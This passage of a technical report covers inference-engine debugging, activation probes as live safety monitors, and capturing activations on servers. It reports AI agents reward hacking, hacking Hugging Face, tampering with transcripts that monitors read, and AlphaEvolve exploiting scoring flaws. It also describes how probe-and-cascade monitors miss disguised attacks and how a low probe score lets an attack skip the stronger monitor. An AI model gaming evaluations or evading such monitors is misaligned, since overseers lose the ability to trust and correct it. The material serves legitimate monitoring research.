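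Gu and colleagues gave this matching to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which named three components that might be at fault. On 17 known faults, the faulty component was among the three in 80% of single attempts, a much higher rate than two general coding agents achieved. Each diagnosis cost about $30. The system also explained four open bug reports, and the engines' developers confirmed all four diagnoses. However, the team had left out 24 of the 36 model and kernel faults in its original study because they were hard to reproduce, with some needing particular hardware or very large models.

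### Debugging aids

Hugging Face's Transformers library has a tool for this kind of comparison, `model_addition_debugger_context`. According to Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes*, it records the inputs and outputs of a model's components during one pass. It writes one file summarizing their shapes, averages and ranges, and another containing the values. A developer traces both implementations and compares the files. The tool keeps only the first and last layers unless the developer sets `do_prune_layers=False`. It can also miss steps inside external kernels.

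NVIDIA's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, originally compiled the whole model in advance, so a developer had to choose what to record before building it. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* describes how to mark an activation with `register_network_output`, build the model with `--enable_debug_output`, and run it with `--debug_mode` so that the software prints the activation at every step. NVIDIA has since refocused its documentation on PyTorch and removed the pages on the older workflow, according to its *Release Notes*.

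Some projects compare activations automatically. SGLang's *Nightly Precision Regression Testing* describes a job that sends the engine a fixed prompt every night and compares each layer's residual-stream vectors with those from the previous run. If they are close enough, the new vectors become the baseline. The test should catch a sudden change, but it can't find a fault that was there from the start, and small changes could add up without any of them failing the test.

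### Three faults in Claude, 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping faults in its serving systems.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a future version that could handle much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. Anthropic corrected the routing.

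The second fault made Claude write tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave these tokens a high probability. Anthropic restored the earlier setting and added a test for unexpected characters.

The third fault made the software choose tokens wrongly. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different top tokens. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug they didn't know about. The bug affected *approximate top-k*, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, and sometimes made it return completely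 wrong results for certain batch sizes.

Engineers isolated the third fault with a small program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on TPUs. This test also compared a suspect implementation with a trusted one, but for a single operation instead of a whole model. Comparing layers probably wouldn't have helped, because the error occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities. Recording more data could have hidden the bug, because it behaved differently when debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

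Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

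Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests in batches, and many kernels add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, so other people's requests can change the rounding in yours. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change the answer.

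Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can answer the same prompt differently because batch size changes the order of addition. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. In the lab's tests, the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result each time, but multiplying one row by itself gave a different result from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. The company rewrote the kernels so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 of the model's answers then matched. In a separate speed test, its improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for standard vLLM. SGLang has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

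*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs, like batch size, can change a model's answers. A different answer at temperature zero therefore doesn't prove there is a bug. Anyone comparing two implementations should keep the batch size the same and check whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

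### The mismatch between training and serving

Small numerical differences can do more damage when developers use a serving engine to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. For speed, developers usually generate the answers with a serving engine and calculate the weight updates with separate training software. The two programs use the same weights, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that they can assign very different probabilities to the same token. In extreme cases, vLLM gave a token a probability of 1 and the training software gave it 0.

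Measuring the mismatch doesn't require activations, only two probabilities for each token:

δ = log p_train − log p_serve

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The serving copy continued "The problem states" with "that", but the training copy gave a 56% probability to a colon and a blank line. Most tokens in the sentence had nearly the same probability in both copies. In another model, the average difference was small, but for some tokens one copy's probability was about 2.7 times the other's (|δ| ≈ 1).

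To test whether the mismatch does real harm, the researchers built VeXact, a serving engine whose probabilities exactly match the training software's. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on separate competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. Since the mismatch was the only difference between the runs, this is strong evidence that it can ruin training by itself.

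Averages can hide the problem. In another of the team's experiments, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while a standard measure of how far the model had moved from its previous version looked normal. The researchers found the bias only when they separated the tokens whose probability training was meant to raise from those whose probability it was meant to lower.

Yao and colleagues' fix, *truncated importance sampling*, multiplies each token's update by a weight:

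w = min(p_train / p_serve, C)

If the serving engine gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the training software gives it 0.2, the weight is 0.5, because the engine generates that token twice as often as the training software would. The cap C keeps a few unusual tokens from dominating the update. Several training frameworks adopted the method within three weeks. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of correction applies only to each next token given the text before it, and does not account for the serving engine having generated that earlier text too.

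Removing the mismatch altogether avoids this problem but usually reduces speed. In a smaller experiment, Thinking Machines Lab found that training stayed stable when it either removed the mismatch or corrected for it with importance weighting, and that the reward collapsed when it did neither.

### Large activations and low-precision numbers

In many transformers, a few values in the residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. They often appear at the first token, where attention sinks also form. These *massive activations* are part of how the models normally work, but they can cause problems in number formats with fewer bits.

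One problem is overflow. The 16-bit format fp16 can't hold numbers above 65,504, so anything much larger becomes infinity, and later calculations can turn infinity into NaN. The Transformers library includes `DebugUnderflowOverflow` to detect this. According to Hugging Face's *Debugging*, the tool checks every component's weights, inputs and outputs, and when it finds an infinity or a NaN, it lists the smallest and largest values in the components that ran just before. If the maximum goes from 250 to 9,000 to 62,000 and then to infinity, the developer can see where it started to grow.

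Large values can also make the small ones around them less accurate. *Quantisation* saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits, for example as whole numbers from −127 to 127 multiplied by a shared scale. For the values 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 100, the scale has to be about 0.79 to fit the 100. After rounding, 0.5 and 0.8 both become 0.79, and −0.3 becomes 0. Without the 100, the scale could be 0.0063 and the other three values would barely change.

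Another 16-bit format, bf16, can hold much larger numbers than fp16 but is less precise. Adding 1 to 256 in bf16 gives 256, so a running total that goes up by 1 each time stops at 256. Gu and colleagues' benchmark includes a similar fault, in which a running sum in bf16 made vLLM's results for one model differ from Hugging Face's. In another case, a Qwen3 model in NVIDIA's 4-bit format lost accuracy because of an overflow in a vLLM kernel.

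AWS recommends comparing a quantised model with a bf16 version on the same hardware to tell quantisation errors from other faults. If the quantised model loses too much accuracy, a developer can keep the activations in 16 bits and quantise only the weights, or use a separate scale for each channel so that one large value affects fewer others. Poor results can also have causes other than rounding, as in one SGLang case where the software had loaded 16-bit weights without quantising them.

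### When simpler evidence is enough

Comparing token IDs is usually a better first step than recording every layer, because it is much easier and can reveal faults in the input. In one bug that Gu and colleagues diagnosed, vLLM left out the special token that marks the start of a text, which lowered Gemma 3's maths scores.

The next step is to compare the logits. If they match for the same tokens, the problem is probably in how the software chooses tokens, according to Huawei's *Troubleshooting Process*. Token probabilities are also enough to monitor the mismatch between training and serving. Swift's *training inference mismatch* describes a setting that logs this mismatch during training without correcting it.

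Output tests are better for faults that affect only some servers or requests, like Claude's routing error, because a layer-by-layer comparison on a correctly configured server would show no fault. The tests must check the quality of the answers as well as whether the engine runs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), a study of five engines, also concludes that watching for crashes isn't enough.

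Layer-by-layer comparison is most useful when the same tokens produce different logits and the cause is unknown, as with a wrong attention window or incorrectly split weights. It needs a reproducible fault and a reference known to be correct. Gu and colleagues say their method is less suitable for timing errors between simultaneous requests or for faulty hardware, which may not produce the same difference twice.

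## Probes as live detectors, 2023–2026

A detector on a live service must score every conversation as it happens, reducing thousands of activations to one number that software can act on. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a research method. Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI uses them to monitor its own AI agents.

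### How a linear probe works

A linear probe calculates

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is an activation, usually the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. The vector w holds one learned weight for each number in h (4,096 weights for Llama-3.1-8B), and b is a learned offset. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the sum z = w·h + b into a value between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits w and b by logistic regression. The model itself doesn't change. The loss for one example is

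loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the text has the property, such as being dangerous, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose w is (2, −1), b is −1 and the activation is (1.5, 0.5). The sum is 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability of danger. If the label says the text is harmless, training shifts w and b to lower the score. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes (1.88, −1.04), b becomes −1.08, and the probability falls to 77%.

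An even simpler method sets w to the difference between the average activations of the dangerous and harmless examples. It can work with very little data. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes linear detectors for models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One training set contained two examples, and none of the sets included information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

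The developer also has to choose a layer. Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, while the last ones are specialised for predicting the next token, so developers usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B this way. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, placed their probe about 95% of the way through the same model. The two teams were detecting different properties, and the best layer for one may be a poor choice for another.

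### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen dangerous example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two dangerous texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the dangerous text scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

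A live detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to find "high-stakes" conversations, whose text suggests that significant harm could result, such as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. Their best design had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But in the main comparison, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tested as a text monitor caught 55%.

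A probe can have an AUROC of about 0.95 and still catch only 43% of dangerous conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose 43% of the dangerous conversations score above every harmless one, and the other 57% score above 91% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 9%. The AUROC is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.91, or about 0.95, but a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only the first group.

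McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They consider probes more suitable as a first filter, where a false-alarm rate of 20–40% may be acceptable. Even these results may overstate the detectors' performance, because the team removed conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, which a live service can't do.

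### Shortcuts and control tests

An old objection to probes is that a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has computed. For example, a probe might be trained to label words as nouns or verbs. Because the activation for "table" identifies the word, a powerful enough probe could memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the model had never computed its part of speech.

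John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in 2019, called the *control task*. They gave each word a random label, so that "table" might always be a 1 and "river" always a 0, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have computed the labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. A score of 97% on parts of speech is weak evidence about the model if the probe also scores 95% on random labels, but much stronger evidence if it scores only 60% on them. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can memorise less than probes with extra layers.

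For a detector, it matters less whether the model or the probe computes the distinction, as long as the alarms are right. A bigger danger is a *shortcut*, a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but not in live traffic. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They changed the prompts to produce more varied situations and styles. They also trained a *bag-of-words* classifier, which considers only which words occur, not their order, and removed examples it could classify too easily from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with formatting in their harmful-request data.

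Another test uses harmless prompts that look dangerous. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had cybersecurity experts select such prompts, including a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A probe that has only learned to detect security vocabulary will raise false alarms on these.

Evidence conflicts on whether features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) help probes avoid shortcuts. Smith and colleagues' probes did better without them. But Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that, for detecting personal data in a Japanese company's AI agents, probes on SAE features carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, also found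 that SAE features beat raw activations when the probe's input was each feature's highest value in the text. In the same paper, adding a prompt about the property of interest to the text greatly improved probes on raw activations too, especially when training examples were few or unlike the test data. This is less convenient on a live service because the model has to process the extra prompt.

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information the probe reads, and in Wu and colleagues' pronoun experiment the model often did not. *Probing is not enough* proposes removing the probe's direction from the activations to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding the direction to see whether it produces the behaviour.

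A detector can fail both checks and still be useful, because a signal can predict a behaviour without causing it. The checks matter more when someone claims that a model "knows" it is doing something wrong, or expects the detector to keep working after further training. If the model doesn't use the signal, further training could weaken it without changing the model's behaviour.

### From token scores to one verdict

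A probe gives a score for every token, but an operator usually wants one verdict on a prompt or a reply. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any token exceeds the threshold. This makes even tiny error rates add up. If each token has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless reply of 2,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 18%

If errors were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a 2,000-token reply at 1% would mean allowing a false alarm on only about one token in 200,000. In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. If false alarms came in runs of ten, an average rate of one token in 10,000 would affect only about 2% of replies. Developers therefore can't calculate the false-alarm rate for whole replies from the rate per token and have to measure it directly. The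 section on safety oversight discusses what such rates mean for a service with millions of conversations.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem but can miss a few dangerous tokens among many ordinary ones. In an invented example, ordinary tokens score −2 and dangerous ones +4 before the sigmoid, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. More than a third of the tokens must then be dangerous to raise it.

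| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average over 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, including a dangerous passage of 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens, including the same passage | −1.94 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, with one false score of 4 | −1.99 | 4 | −1.4 |

The average detects the dangerous passage in the short text but misses it in the long one, where harmless tokens outweigh it. The highest token score detects both but also raises a false alarm on the harmless text. The rolling average classifies all three texts correctly, but it would miss a danger that appears at only one token.

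Another option is to learn which tokens matter. An *attention probe* has a query vector q, which decides how much weight each token gets, and a value vector v, which scores it:

score = Σ exp(q · h(j)) · (v · h(j)) / Σ exp(q · h(j))

Both sums run over all token positions j. The calculation resembles that of the attention head described at the start of the report, but uses one fixed query for every text. EleutherAI's *Attention probes* presents a version with several heads as a way to avoid choosing a pooling rule by hand. A server can keep both sums and add one term to each when a new token arrives.

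Attention probes can still miss a short passage in a very long text. Suppose one dangerous token has q · h = 5 and every other token has 0. Before dividing by the total, the dangerous token's weight is e⁵, or about 148, while each other token's weight is 1. The dangerous token gets 60% of the attention among 100 ordinary tokens, but less than 0.02% among 900,000.

The best rule for combining scores across tokens depends on what the probe is looking for. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules, and the three that took every token into account did best: the average, the attention probe and an average that gave more weight to high-scoring tokens. Using only the last token gave consistently poor results. The researchers suggest that people often need the whole conversation to tell whether the stakes are high. A request for help with a cyberattack, by contrast, may take up one sentence in a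 huge prompt.

### Gemini and the long-prompt problem

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect harmful requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the activations of one middle layer and trained the probes only on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. In the attack prompts, they put a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the final repository.

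The table shows results for several ways of combining the token scores, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt as a text monitor. The "disguised" attacks are short ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. "Rolling attention" applies an attention probe to every run of ten tokens and takes the highest score. "MultiMax" adds up the highest token score from each of several heads.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
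|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

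The averaging probe looked adequate on short prompts but missed almost every attack in long ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged four out of five harmless long prompts. The moving average, which gives each new token half the weight, did well on attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen little reason to avoid any of these designs.

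Kramár and colleagues chose rolling attention for their further experiments. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory. A probe's design affected its error far more than its random starting point did. The team trained each probe from 100 starting points, and picking the best run typically reduced overall error by only 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the averaging probe to the best design cut the error of a typical run from 6.4% to 2.5%.

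This overall error is a weighted average whose weights reflect what a public service can tolerate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and the company doesn't want to obstruct normal users. A false alarm on a harmless security question counts less than half as much as a missed attack. By this measure, rolling attention scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0%, with wide margins of error. An operator who cared more about catching attacks would set a lower threshold and might choose a different design.

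The team also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs. Starting from an ordinary attention probe, it found a design that did about as well as the team's own. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of new research papers, notes that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in how the team scored its designs.

Google DeepMind used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Deliberate evasion remains a weakness. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of the attacks disguised as stories, about twice as many as the text monitor, though it missed fewer attacks in a collection of known jailbreaks (2.4%, against 8.7%). Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes in the study also read only the user's prompts, so they couldn't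 detect harm that first appears in Gemini's answer.

### Detecting invented facts token by token

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect *hallucinations*, false statements that sound plausible, while the model was writing its answer. A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer would be of little use. The team focused on *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and can be looked up.

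They asked Llama-3.3-70B and other models for detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, scientific topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough evidence. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations.

A label for a whole phrase can be misleading for individual tokens. If someone was born in 2001 and the model writes "born in 2002", only the last digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

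loss = (1 − ω) · Σ c(i) · L(y(i), p(i)) + ω · Σ L(y(s), max p(i) within s)

L is the logistic regression loss given earlier. The first sum compares every token's score with its label, and c(i) gives tokens inside an entity ten times the weight of other tokens. The second sum runs over whole entities s and compares only the highest score in each with its label. Training starts with ω at 0, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and gradually raises ω to 1. By the end, training pushes the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each false entity and a low score to every token in each true entity.

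On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. *Semantic entropy*, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes far more computation. Training LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, alongside the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. Unlike the probe alone, the adapters change the model, so the team had to add a penalty to keep its behaviour close to the original.

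These scores measure how well a probe matches Claude's labels, so even a probe with a perfect score would repeat Claude's many mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also found that the probes, though trained only on entities, detected wrong answers to maths problems. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but not the other way round. Probes trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by other models. The team takes this as a sign that the probes had learned general patterns of hallucination. It also means that some of the signal comes from the text itself rather than from the original model's uncertainty about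 its answer.

As a demonstration, the team made a model decline to answer when the probe's score was too high. Such a system can stop a false citation before the user reads it, whereas a fact-checking service has to extract each claim from the finished text and search for evidence.

### Reward hacking

AI agents are harder to monitor because what matters may be how an agent reached its result. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the test that scores a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which text monitors read.

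Goodfire's researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without cheating, and used the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets as a direction for cheating. To check that the direction didn't just reflect an accident of the examples, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described an AI system that was supposed to turn aerial photos into street maps and back, but hid information in the maps that let it recreate the photos. Neither text looks like the training examples, so this is good evidence that the direction doesn't just track a simple feature of the code. It doesn't show that the direction causes models to cheat.

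Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. It used a broad definition of reward hacking that included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently. These behaviors are less serious than breaking into a company's servers, so a developer might want separate alarms for them.

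Goodfire reports that its probes worked on data quite unlike their training examples and caught cheating that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. This is an important advantage if models are getting better at controlling what they write, but the comparison also depends on how many false alarms each monitor raises. The company suggests using the probes during training to pause a run when cheating begins, or to find impossible tasks and broken tests that encourage it.

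Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Our Series B* describes a platform for designing and monitoring models, which the company deploys with its customers. Live monitors are one of the platform's main uses.

### Cascades and what they cost

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. For an 8-billion-parameter model with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 8,000 additions and multiplications per token. Having another model of that size read the same token takes about 16 billion, or two million times as many. The measured reduction in compute varies with the probe and the text monitor being compared. McKenzie and colleagues report a factor of about a million, and Kramár and colleagues report a factor of more than 10,000. Compute for the whole monitoring system may fall by less, because the serving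 software still has to get the activations to the probe, which the next section covers.

In a *cascade*, the probe runs on every exchange, and a language model reads only the exchanges that the probe flags. In the simplest version, the language model makes the final decision on every flagged exchange. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the language model confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the probe flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the language model wrongly confirms 2% of those, 0.2% of harmless exchanges end in a false alarm. The language model removes most false alarms but can't recover attacks that the probe missed, so the probe needs a low threshold.

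Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead:

- At or below t₁, the system accepts the exchange as harmless.
- Between t₁ and t₂, the language model decides.
- At or above t₂, the system treats the exchange as an attack.

A cascade sends a prompt to a language model only when the probe is unsure. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another cascade did slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe adds very little to the cost, so sending 8% of prompts to Flash costs about 8% as much as sending all of them.

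Probes and text monitors make different mistakes, so combining them can produce lower error than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a language model could improve results even when that model was worse than the probe. Their cascade sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to the language model, then averaged the two scores. This worked on test sets in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. On a live service where nearly all traffic is harmless, the median conversation would be clearly harmless and the rule would send the wrong conversations to the language model, so an operator would have to set the thresholds differently.

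Several companies have adopted some form of this design. *AI safety at the frontier* compares Google DeepMind's version with one from Anthropic, which probes all the model's layers instead of one, reads the model's answers as well as the user's prompts, and checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of internal monitoring. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

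One of the Gemini paper's co-authors, in the discussion around *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends a language model rather than a probe for most classification tasks. The language model needs no training set, and a developer can change what it looks for by editing a prompt. A probe makes more sense when there is too much traffic for a language model to read, when an alarm has to come before the next token, or when the text may not show what the monitored model is doing.

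In a cascade, t₁ is the most important threshold for safety because exchanges that score below it get no further automated check. An attacker who gets a low score from the probe therefore also avoids the better monitor, the language model. Operators can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the language model anyway. If attacks are rare, the sample has to be large. With one missed attack per 100,000 exchanges, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time.

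## Capturing activations inside a serving engine, 2026

A linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, but it first needs activations from the model. On a researcher's own machine, a forward hook can capture them with a few lines of code. On a busy server, the same hook can cut the model's speed by more than half, mix up users' activations, or read the wrong array without raising an error. In 2026 several teams published tools that try to avoid these problems, mostly for vLLM.

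### Why research hooks fail on a server

A serving engine processes many requests together to keep its GPUs busy. With *continuous batching*, it picks a new mixture of tokens for each pass through the model. One request might supply a single new token and another a 500-token piece of its prompt. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the engine joins these tokens into one flat array with a row per token. A hook receives that array without labels for which request each row belongs to, and the rows shift between passes as some requests finish and others join.

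*CUDA graphs* are a bigger obstacle. Normally, the CPU launches each GPU routine separately. When a model generates one token at a time, many routines finish so quickly that launching them accounts for much of the runtime. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single launch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that replay requires the same memory addresses and array sizes every time. Engines therefore record graphs for a range of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so a batch of 31 tokens can use a graph for 32 with one dummy token added. They use graphs mainly for decode, because prompts vary too much in length.

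Replaying a graph doesn't run any Python, so PyTorch forward hooks never fire. Tools that rely on these hooks have to switch graphs off and launch every routine separately, which developers call *eager mode*. In tests by *ProbeX*, an open-source monitoring project, eager mode added 194% to the time per token in vLLM and 76% in SGLang when handling one request at a time. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Python hook reduced vLLM's throughput to 35–49% of normal.

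Most newer tools avoid this by including the copy in the recording. A small GPU operation copies the activation to a fixed address, and every replay repeats the copy. *ProbeX* reports that this added about 0% to the time per token in its tests.

Fused attention needs a different solution because the routine discards each block's scores right after using them. Blum and colleagues modified the routine to save only the attention weights above a chosen threshold. A key's share of the attention can only shrink as more keys are processed, so the routine can safely discard any key whose share is already below the threshold.

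Saving only attention weights of at least 0.1 keeps at most ten per query in each head, since each query's weights sum to one. For a 10,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, that means saving at most about 100 million weights instead of 50 billion. In a test with longer prompts, saving weights this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing them. But if an attention sink takes 95% of a head's attention, every other weight falls below 0.1 and isn't saved, even if it matters.

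### How much data there is

Even a perfect copying method can't save everything for long. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and residual vectors of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the residual stream alone takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

per token. That is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens. A server that handles 10,000 tokens per second would produce 13 gigabytes of residual vectors every second and more than a petabyte a day. The text would take about 40 kilobytes per second.

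Operators can capture far less data by deciding in advance what they need. One layer's activations take 16 kilobytes per token, so a probe that reads that layer only at the last token of the prompt needs 16 kilobytes per request. If the probe also runs on the GPU, only its score, about four bytes, has to leave the GPU.

Larger analyses on the GPU slow token generation. When Blum and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on one layer, the average time between tokens rose by 2.6–9.1%, depending on the model. With five layers, it rose by 13.5–42.8%. The autoencoders also took memory from the key-value cache, so the server could handle fewer requests at once.

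### vLLM Hook

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's plug-in, which can save activations without changing the model's answer (*passive programming*) or change activations as the model runs (*active programming*). A developer lists the relevant layers, heads or token positions in a configuration file. *Workers* inside the engine then capture or change the activations, and *analysers* turn the saved ones into a result, such as a risk score.

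One passive example looks for prompt injections. The configuration file for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads. The worker saves each head's keys and its query for the last token. The analyser recomputes the attention weights from these, then calculates what share of the attention goes to the original instructions rather than to the user's text. A low share suggests that injected text has drawn the model away from its instructions. This gets around fused attention with little computation because it needs only one row of weights per head.

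In a demonstration in *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a request took 1.060 seconds without this check and 1.072 seconds with it. Using a separate call to ask the same model to look for an injection brought the time to 1.153 seconds. Active programming also added little time. Steering a small Microsoft model took about 2.7 seconds on vLLM, almost the same as running it without steering, compared with 25 seconds in Hugging Face's software.

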